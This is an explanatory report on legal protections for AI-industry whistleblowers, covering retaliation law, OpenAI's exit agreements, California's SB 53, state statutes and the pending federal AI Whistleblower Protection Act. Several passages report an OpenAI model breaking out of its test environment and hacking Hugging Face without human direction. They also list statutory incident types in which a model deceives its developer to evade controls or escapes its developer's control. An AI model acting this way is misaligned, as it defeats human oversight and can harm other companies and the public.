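# Protected disclosures for AI workers: internal reporting, regulator reporting and refusal to take part in unsafe work

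## What is a protected disclosure, and why has it become an issue at AI companies?

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employer cannot legally punish a worker for making. Most warnings given at work are not protected. Whistleblower statutes set conditions on what the worker reports, who receives the report and what the worker believed at the time. A worker who fails to meet one condition can lose protection, even if the danger proves serious. The issue became prominent at AI companies in May 2024, when journalists revealed that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had made departing employees give up either their freedom to criticise the company or the equity they had earned there.

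### Employment at will

Under the US doctrine of employment at will, either side may end the employment at any time, and the employer needs no good reason. Montana is the only state to have replaced this doctrine with a statute that requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. In other states, a dismissed worker must show that an exception applies: a contract that promises more, a statute that forbids the particular motive (such as race or union activity), or public policy. The public policy exception stops an employer from firing someone for serving on a jury, for example, because the dismissal would defeat a purpose that the state has written into law. California's courts accept only policies based in a constitution, a statute or a regulation. So a worker fired for telling colleagues that a product is dangerous has no claim unless an exception covers what she did.

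In a hypothetical case, an engineer works in California for a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. The company has published a safety framework, a document that states how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a result exceeds a set limit. California law has required the largest developers to publish one since 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Shortly before a launch, a test result exceeds the limit, and the engineer's manager tells her to release the model to customers anyway.

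She can object to her manager, tell a government agency, tell Congress, speak publicly, or refuse to carry out the launch. The law treats these as separate acts even when the facts behind them are the same, so a statute that protects her for one may not protect her for another. Refusal differs from the others because she can refuse without disclosing anything, since her manager already knows the test result.

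### What a worker has to show

If the company punishes the engineer, she can bring a retaliation claim. The wording varies by statute, but the claim generally has four elements. She must have done something the statute protects. The employer must have known about it, or at least suspected it. The employer must have taken an adverse action against her, such as dismissal, demotion, a threat or blacklisting. And there must be a causal link between her act and the punishment. Statutes differ on how strong that link must be and who has to prove it.

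A pending lawsuit illustrates these elements. Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it and its parent SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim allegedly complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety in its chatbot Grok. Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly rejected the proposed safeguards and then fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was to present on AI safety to the company's leadership. The complaints are the protected act, the supervisor's awareness of them is the knowledge, the dismissal is the adverse action, and its timing is evidence of cause. These are one side's allegations, and neither company had responded to Reuters when it published the report.

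According to the lawsuit, Kim warned that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". That wording matters because California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of legal violations. A complaint only that Grok was dangerous would have been a weaker basis for a claim.

Cause is often the hardest element to prove, since an employer can nearly always give another reason. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. An outsider cannot tell from the sequence of events which account is true.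 Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages remaining employees from speaking up, which seems right whichever side is telling the truth.

Under most whistleblower statutes, a worker who is wrong about the danger can still be protected if her belief was reasonable. She must actually have believed what she reported (the subjective test), and it must be something a person with the same knowledge could have believed (the objective test). In *Lachance v. White* (1999), a case about a federal employee, a US appeals court based the objective test on what a disinterested observer could reasonably conclude from the facts that the employee knew or could readily find out.

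Suppose the engineer reports the test result, and a week later a colleague discovers that the testing software was faulty and the model had been under the limit. Her report was mistaken, but her belief was reasonable if she had no ready way to learn of the fault. Her belief would be much harder to defend if the colleague had explained the fault to her before she made the report. The reasonable-belief standard suits workplaces where people know only some of the facts. If the law protected only accurate reports, a worker could lose protection because of facts her employer had kept from her.

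A reasonable belief can protect a worker who is wrong about the facts, but only if the disclosure concerns a subject the statute covers. An engineer who is right about a danger can still be unprotected if the statute covers only violations of law and the danger violates none.

### A patchwork of statutes

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead legislated sector by sector. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists protections for nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. These laws have often followed scandals. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act came after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. The European Union instead adopted a directive in 2019 that applies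 across many fields of EU law.

In the United States, a worker's protection depends on where she works and what she reports. An AI engineer who reports that her company has misled its investors may be protected by securities law, but no federal statute was written specifically to protect her if she reports that a model could help someone build a weapon. The bill meant to fill that gap, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

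State law offers only partial protection. California forbids retaliation against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. But the statute does not cover reports of serious risks to public safety that involve no violation. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* treats this as the most important gap to close. Most other states have the same limit, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception.

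This limit matters more in AI than in older industries, where regulators have had decades to turn known dangers into rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives an example very close to the engineer's case. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk and yet break no law. California has since changed part of this for the largest developers with SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but the point still holds elsewhere.

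Sayidali and colleagues test existing law against a real incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees.

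There are reasons to keep legal protection limited to reports of violations. Courts decide every day whether conduct breaks a rule, whereas specialists disagree in good faith about how dangerous a new model is, and a company must be able to settle such disagreements and move on. Companies also have legitimate secrets, and a careless disclosure could give a rival a valuable method or an attacker a working exploit. Sayidali and colleagues respond to the concern that a standard based on danger would be too vague by arguing that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" danger standard for decades, and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. This is good evidence that judges can apply the standard, but it comes from government workplaces, and judges have rarely had to apply the standard to a forecast about what an AI model might do.

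AI also fits the patchwork badly because outsiders can see so little. A regulator cannot ask for a test result, for example, without knowing that the test took place. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures taken against them and 15% for the effects of models once in use. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) quotes Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, giving the information gap between companies and regulators as a reason for legislating.

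Evidence from other fields suggests that authorities can depend heavily on insiders. Luskin reports that whistleblower tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. The figure is better evidence of what insiders know than of the effect of protecting them from retaliation, because the federal fraud statute also pays whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers.

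### OpenAI's exit agreements

The controversy of May 2024 was about the contracts OpenAI gave departing employees. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise it for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned by working there.

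A non-disparagement clause of this sort goes further than an ordinary confidentiality agreement. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the clause would have barred criticism based on facts that were already public. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing, and Sayidali and colleagues report that the equity at stake for him was worth nearly $2 million.

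Retaliation law was poorly suited to this threat, which deterred disclosures before they were made. A former employee who signed and stayed silent had made no disclosure, so there was no protected act for the company to punish. LawAI therefore warns that companies can neutralise a whistleblower statute with broad nondisclosure agreements unless the statute makes those agreements unenforceable.

OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 18 May and said he had not known about the equity provision. Days later Vox obtained company documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released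 former staff from it unless the obligation was mutual, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles. In July a group of whistleblowers reported the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

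They addressed their four demands to the companies, not to legislators:

- A company should neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- It should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
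- It should let them raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last demand was the most contentious, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, but said people should remain free to go public until then.

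### What OpenAI changed

Part of OpenAI's response, an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line, predated the news about its exit agreements. The hotline opened in March or April 2024 (the company has given both months). In July, OpenAI told a group of senators that its employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) were not satisfied and wrote to Altman, asking how many reports the hotline had received and whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted.

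OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and a revised version in January 2026. In the revised version, OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs further attention. Staff may go to outside authorities without telling the company first.

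OpenAI has met the letter's demands only in part. It has largely given up the non-disparagement clauses. It has an anonymous reporting channel, but its own compliance team runs the channel and no independent organisation receives the reports. Staff may report concerns to regulators but mostly may not disclose them to the public. The policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and only its appendix for the European Union describes circumstances in which the law may protect a public disclosure. When it announced the revision, OpenAI (2026) said that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures, and cited national security as a reason.

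A promise of this kind is also weaker than a statute. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, cautions that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. US technology companies routinely include at-will disclaimers that preserve management's full discretion. If the invented engineer worked at OpenAI, the policy would cover her report, because its first example of a safety concern is noncompliance with the company's own safety framework. If OpenAI dismissed her anyway, she would probably need a statute to win her case.

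## Which laws and bills cover AI workers, and what may they report?

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a whistleblower statute for AI workers, so their protection depends mostly on the state they work in and whether the company has broken a law. California has special rules for the developers of the largest models, but if a danger breaks no law, they protect warnings about it only when it is enormous. The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois protect warnings about smaller dangers. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) would protect more people than California's law, for a wider range of warnings.

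| Law or bill | Who may report | Danger that breaks no law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Every employee | Not covered | In force |
| SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Only a catastrophic risk | In force |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Covered | In force |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Covered | In force |
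| Utah HB 286 | Employees of frontier developers | Covered | Apparently not enacted |
| AWPA | Employees and independent contractors | Covered if the company fails to respond appropriately | Pending |
| Great American AI Act, section 113 | Employees and independent contractors | Not covered | Discussion draft |

### Violations of law in California

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies to employees in every industry. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. According to a legislative digest on LegiPlex, she is protected even if disclosing such information is part of her job. This matters for safety testers because their job is to report failures.

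SB 53 expanded what workers can report under the general statute by giving AI companies new legal duties. A frontier developer must publish a report on each new model. It must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within a day if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee, whatever their role, can report a breach of these duties under the general statute.

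The engineer whose manager orders a release above the safety limit is therefore fairly well placed to make a protected report if her employer is a large frontier developer whose framework forbids the release. But the company writes the framework, and if it lets senior managers approve exceptions, the release may comply. The company can also amend the framework, as long as it publishes a justification. Employees have fewer violations to report when their company promises less in its framework.

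### Catastrophic risks in California

SB 53 adds a separate and much narrower protection for reporting dangers that break no law, in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects only covered employees, and the danger they report must be specific, substantial and the result of a catastrophic risk.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the four kinds of incident:

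- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this causes injury, death or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

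It is unclear how many people this definition covers. LawAI points out that anyone in information security helps to protect model weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading could cover only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that workers should not have to wait for such dramatic events before they can report. The text does not require this, because the employee need only be responsible for the *risk* of an incident, even if none has happened. The uncertainty is still a problem because a worker must guess how a court would classify her job before she speaks, and a colleague in another team who saw the same test result may have no protection for the same warning.

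The risk must also be catastrophic, meaning that it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and calls the threshold unprecedented. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk meets the threshold. But forecasts of harm from a new model vary widely, and an employer can usually find an expert with a lower estimate.

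All of this harm must come from a single incident. LawAI warns that the risk might not be reportable if a model threatened hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. For example, a chatbot that encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves could lead to more than 50 deaths over a year without any one incident coming close to that number.

Finally, the incident must be one of three kinds: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a criminal directs with the model's help does not count, however many people it harms. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity. Luskin objects to this exclusion, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed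 people's health.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how these conditions combine. OpenAI's model hacked another company without human direction, which looks like one of the listed kinds of conduct. To qualify under the catastrophic-risk rule, an employee who had foreseen this and warned the authorities would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A correct prediction of a break-in at a few technology companies would probably not have met that threshold.

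Neither of California's protections covers independent contractors. LawAI considers this a serious gap because AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Some of these contractors may legally be employees, whatever their contracts say. California's Labor Code presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the company shows that she is free from its control, works outside its usual business and has an independent trade. But the code has many exceptions for professional services, and a contractor would have to litigate her employment status after losing the work. LawAI also notes that SB 53, unlike the EU directive, does not protect a whistleblower's relatives, although couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

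### Which companies does SB 53 reach?

SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks applies only at companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. On 26 January 2026, LawAI identified two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to count as large. xAI probably does now too, because the revenue test includes affiliated companies and xAI became part of SpaceX in February.

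Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was not on that list. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A company needs only one model above that threshold to be a frontier developer, and "most" suggests that at least one Claude model crossed it. Anthropic is therefore probably a frontier developer, but an employee there could not safely have inferred this from public estimates.

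The statement also shows that training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model may be. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported a similar case in 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing power in pretraining, the first stage of training, than its predecessor. SB 53 partly allows for this by counting later training as well. But a company with a more efficient training method could build a leading model and stay below the law's compute threshold. Its safety staff would then have no protection in California for reporting a catastrophic risk that didn't involve a violation of the law.

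### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York protects more people than California and does not require the danger to be catastrophic. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers employees, former employees and individual contractors, so a freelance AI tester is better protected there than in California. Covered workers may report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. The RAISE Act, New York's frontier-safety law, has no whistleblower chapter, but workers can report breaches of it under section 740.

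Illinois whistleblower law, like New York's, extends beyond violations of law, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only exception among the states. Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois also has a frontier-safety statute, SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill lists beside SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An Illinois employee who reports a breach of SB 315 can rely on the general Act, because the breach violates state law.

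Utah considered a third approach in HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The bill used SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk for companies' safety plans but not for whistleblowers. Any employee of a frontier developer, not only those working in safety, could have reported a specific and substantial threat to public health or safety, or to the health or safety of a minor. The employee would not have had to estimate casualties, and a chatbot that endangered one child would have qualified. The bill again left out contractors. It apparently did not become law. It would have taken effect in May 2026, but in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office named only the laws of California, New York and Illinois as frontier-safety laws that a federal bill would displace.

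### When does the Sarbanes-Oxley Act apply?

Workers in any state may have a federal claim if their employer's shares trade publicly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects workers who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, fraud against shareholders, or violations of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. It applies to companies that have registered a class of securities under the Securities Exchange Act or must file periodic reports with the Commission.

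Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, but the whistleblower section will cover the company only when its registration takes effect. Anthropic was still preparing its stock-market debut in early November, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Even then, the engineer would need to connect the unsafe release to something the company had told investors, because a danger to the public would not be enough. If the company had assured investors that it follows its safety framework, her report that it does not could concern securities fraud. A general warning in a prospectus does not settle the matter either way. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic's prospectus warns of potential existential risks to humanity. Such a warning would make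 it hard for investors to claim later that the risks were not disclosed, but they could still have been misled about the company's precautions.

Whether the Act protects a worker can depend on how it defines an employer. The Labor Department at first read the definition narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress responded in 2010 by adding subsidiaries and affiliates, as *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of a public company's contractors. US staff of Google DeepMind can already use the Act because their employer is a subsidiary of Alphabet, a public company.

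### What the AWPA would allow workers to report

The AWPA would remove most of these distinctions between companies. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work, regardless of revenue or computing power. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, so both an engineer at OpenAI and a hospital technician who reports a dangerous diagnostic system could qualify. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

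The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) defines two kinds of problem that a worker could report. One is an "AI security vulnerability", which is any failure or lapse in security that could allow a person, including a foreign entity, to acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. The technology must be at or above the state of the art when the lapse occurs. The lapse only has to make acquisition possible, so an employee could report badly protected model weights before anyone had taken them. The definition does not obviously cover a user who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, because that user does not acquire the technology itself.

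An "AI violation" is either a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a violation of federal law that is related to AI or committed while someone develops, deploys or uses it.

This part of the AWPA covers only breaches of *federal* law, but the states have passed most of the rules written for frontier developers. Gitau and colleagues point out that it would not protect a researcher who reports a breach of California's framework requirements, and they propose adding state laws that relate to AI. The Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees already covers "any law, rule, or regulation" without distinguishing federal from state law. Unless Congress adds state laws, a worker who reports a breach of SB 53 would have to show that it also involved a danger of the kind the AWPA covers to be protected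 under the AWPA.

The AWPA sets no casualty threshold for such a danger, but courts limit what counts as substantial and specific. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a case about a federal employee, an appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions did not qualify. Under this approach, a failed safety test on a model due for release next week is a much stronger basis for a report than a researcher's worry about what a model might do several generations from now, even if the later harm could be far greater.

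### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The AWPA's most disputed wording protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a substantial and specific danger. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal employee can report the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues say that no other federal whistleblower law uses the AWPA's wording. They argue that it creates a double burden of proof because the worker must establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to almost any measure it had taken, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker's report was never protected.

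The bill's text weakens part of this argument because it protects information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation. She would only have to prove that a person who knew what she knew could have thought the response was inadequate, not that it was. If the company had added a filter that she had seen fail in testing, the filter would not defeat her claim. She would still have to show that two beliefs were reasonable, but that is much easier than proving two facts.

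Timing is a harder problem. Suppose the engineer reports the test result an hour after finding it, before any manager has seen it. The company has not yet failed to respond, because it has had no chance to. Read literally, the bill might not protect her until the company had ignored the danger. The original example avoids this problem because her manager knows the result and has ordered the release anyway.

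The requirement of a failure may be meant to keep the law focused on misconduct and to discourage workers from sending regulators confidential details of problems that colleagues are already fixing. All frontier models carry some danger, and a company that has found a danger and is dealing with it competently has done nothing wrong. Gitau and colleagues see no clear benefit in the phrase and would delete it. Deleting it seems better because the requirement that a danger be substantial and specific already filters out trivial reports, while the phrase puts prompt warnings most at risk.

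### Outside evaluators

AI companies increasingly let outside organisations test their models before release or examine their internal records. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the non-profit METR access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, ETV Bharat reported. People at these organisations may discover that a company has reported its test results selectively or plans to release a model despite alarming results.

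The AWPA would probably not protect outside evaluators from the company they examine. Gitau and colleagues explain that evaluators usually work for their own organisation, often under an unpaid partnership with the developer. Because the developer does not pay them, it is not their employer under the bill. A freelance tester whom the developer pays directly would be covered as an independent contractor, although an unpaid evaluator may have seen the same evidence.

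An evaluator would have some protection. Her own organisation is an employer under the bill, and the bill does not require a report to a government body to be about the employer's own conduct. If the organisation dismissed her to placate the developer, she could apparently bring a claim against it. The developer could still end the partnership, withdraw her access or refuse to work with her again. An organisation that depends on such access therefore has reason to keep its staff quiet, which it could do without dismissing anyone.

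Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. The developer would count as an employer even if it paid nothing. They cite a 2013 law that protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing, although the government does not employ them. The precedent supports the principle that protection should depend on the work someone does rather than on who employs them. It is less helpful in deciding what a court should restore to an evaluator who has lost access rather than a job. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation.

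### Where the federal bills stand

The AWPA has gained support but made little formal progress. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill was referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had urged the HELP chairman to back the bill. In June 2026, more than a year after the bill was introduced, the *S. 1792* page on LegisLetter, a bill tracker, still listed the referral as the latest action.

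Grassley has tried two ways to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. In late September, according to Legal 500, Grassley sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no member objects, but the attempt failed.

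The House has passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212. It would create a Pentagon programme, with whistleblower protections, for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A programme inside the Defense Department would be far narrower than the AWPA.

If neither route succeeds before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the AWPA will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so the change won't necessarily hurt it.

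Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Section 113 would protect employees and independent contractors, but only when they report violations of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. The draft would also require large developers to comply with their safety frameworks, so the engineer could report her manager's order, but section 113 would not protect her if she reported a danger that the framework had failed to anticipate.

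Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and its official summary lists no whistleblower section. Its sponsors may still support whistleblower protections, since Obernolte also co-sponsors the AWPA. But passing the FRONTIER Act alone would impose new safety duties on AI companies without protecting the employees most likely to notice a breach. Saxena reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the separate bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported later in September that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, was promising "steady hands" but no legislation.

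Other federal bills do not appear to fill the gap. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep the means to suspend them or shut them down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the bill but mentions no protection for workers. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up testing before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Lau and colleagues' July description of it mentions no whistleblower clause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban but lists no protection for an employee who reports them.

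These bills could still help some whistleblowers indirectly. Each would create new violations of federal law, which employees in California could report under the state's general statute. An employee in a state without such a statute might know of a serious federal crime and have no comparable protection for reporting it.

### What would federal preemption leave?

Several of the federal proposals would also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. The AWPA has no such clause and would add to any protection a state already gives.

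Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, laws that apply generally would stay in force. California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act all apply generally.

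It is less certain whether SB 53's whistleblower sections would survive. They concern retaliation, which section 9 does not list. But the summary names SB 53 as a target, and the sections apply only to frontier developers, so they are not general laws. A court would probably have to decide. Even if the sections survived, California's transparency duties would not, so employees would have no breaches of those duties to report.

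Federal duties would partly replace them. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so the engineer in California could use section 1102.5 to report a breach of the framework as a violation of federal law. Large developers would also have to tell the government about catastrophic risks from their models. A company that hid such a risk would be breaking the law, and any employee in California could report it, not only those covered by SB 53. If the company reported the risk but carried on regardless, there might be no violation, and an employee's protection would depend on SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule still being in force.

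The Great American AI Act draft threatens SB 53 more directly. For three years, its section 121 would displace any state law that specifically targets AI model development, while leaving general laws in place. In exchange, section 113 would protect workers, but not when they report dangers that break no law. Covered employees in California would be worse off, while contractors there and workers in states with weak whistleblower laws would be better off.

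Senate negotiators have been working on a separate bill that would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would have overridden some state laws too, and the company promised to rewrite that wording after safety advocates objected. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since opposed broad preemption of state laws, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

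## Is a worker protected for telling a supervisor or using a company channel?

A worker who warns her manager is legally protected only if the statute lists people inside the company as permitted recipients. The AWPA and both California rules do, but none of them protects a warning to just any colleague. SB 53 also requires large developers to accept some internal reports that its ban on retaliation does not cover.

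### Why internal reports need their own clause

Paul Somers was a vice president of Digital Realty Trust, a real estate company, from 2010 to 2014. The company fired him after he told senior management about possible violations of securities law, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. He had not told the Securities and Exchange Commission. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, and two lower courts sided with him, but in February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him.

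The case arose from a conflict between two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. One defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation to the Commission. The other forbids retaliation for several kinds of disclosure, including any protected by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports to a supervisor. Somers relied on the ban on retaliation. The Court held that the definition governs the whole provision, so the Act protects only people who have reported to the Commission. Vanatko (2018), in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, notes that the Court rejected a broader reading that would have included internal reports.

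Sarbanes-Oxley would have suited Somers better. It protects both internal and external whistleblowers, as the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections* (2018) notes. But it requires a worker to file an administrative complaint before suing, and Somers did not seek its protection.

Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, called the decision "devastating" because most whistleblowers go to their managers or compliance departments first. The law firm Goodwin, in *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018), expected the ruling to encourage employees to skip the company and go straight to the Commission. The Court's reading is hard to fault because the definition is explicit. But it means that a statute can cover the right wrongdoing and still fail to protect a worker who reports it to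 the people best able to fix it, so a law for AI workers has to name those people as recipients of protected reports.

### Who can receive an internal report under the AWPA?

Under section 3(a)(3) of the AWPA, in the U.S. Senate text, a worker may report to a person with "supervisory authority" over her at her employer. The phrase plainly covers her manager, and probably everyone above her manager. It is less clear whether it covers a project lead who assigns her tasks but has no say over her pay or her job.

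She may also report to anyone else working for the employer who she reasonably believes has authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate the misconduct", or authority to take any other action to address it. "Discover" covers an internal auditor who can find a problem but not stop it. "Any other action" is broader and could cover an engineer who can pull a model from the release queue.

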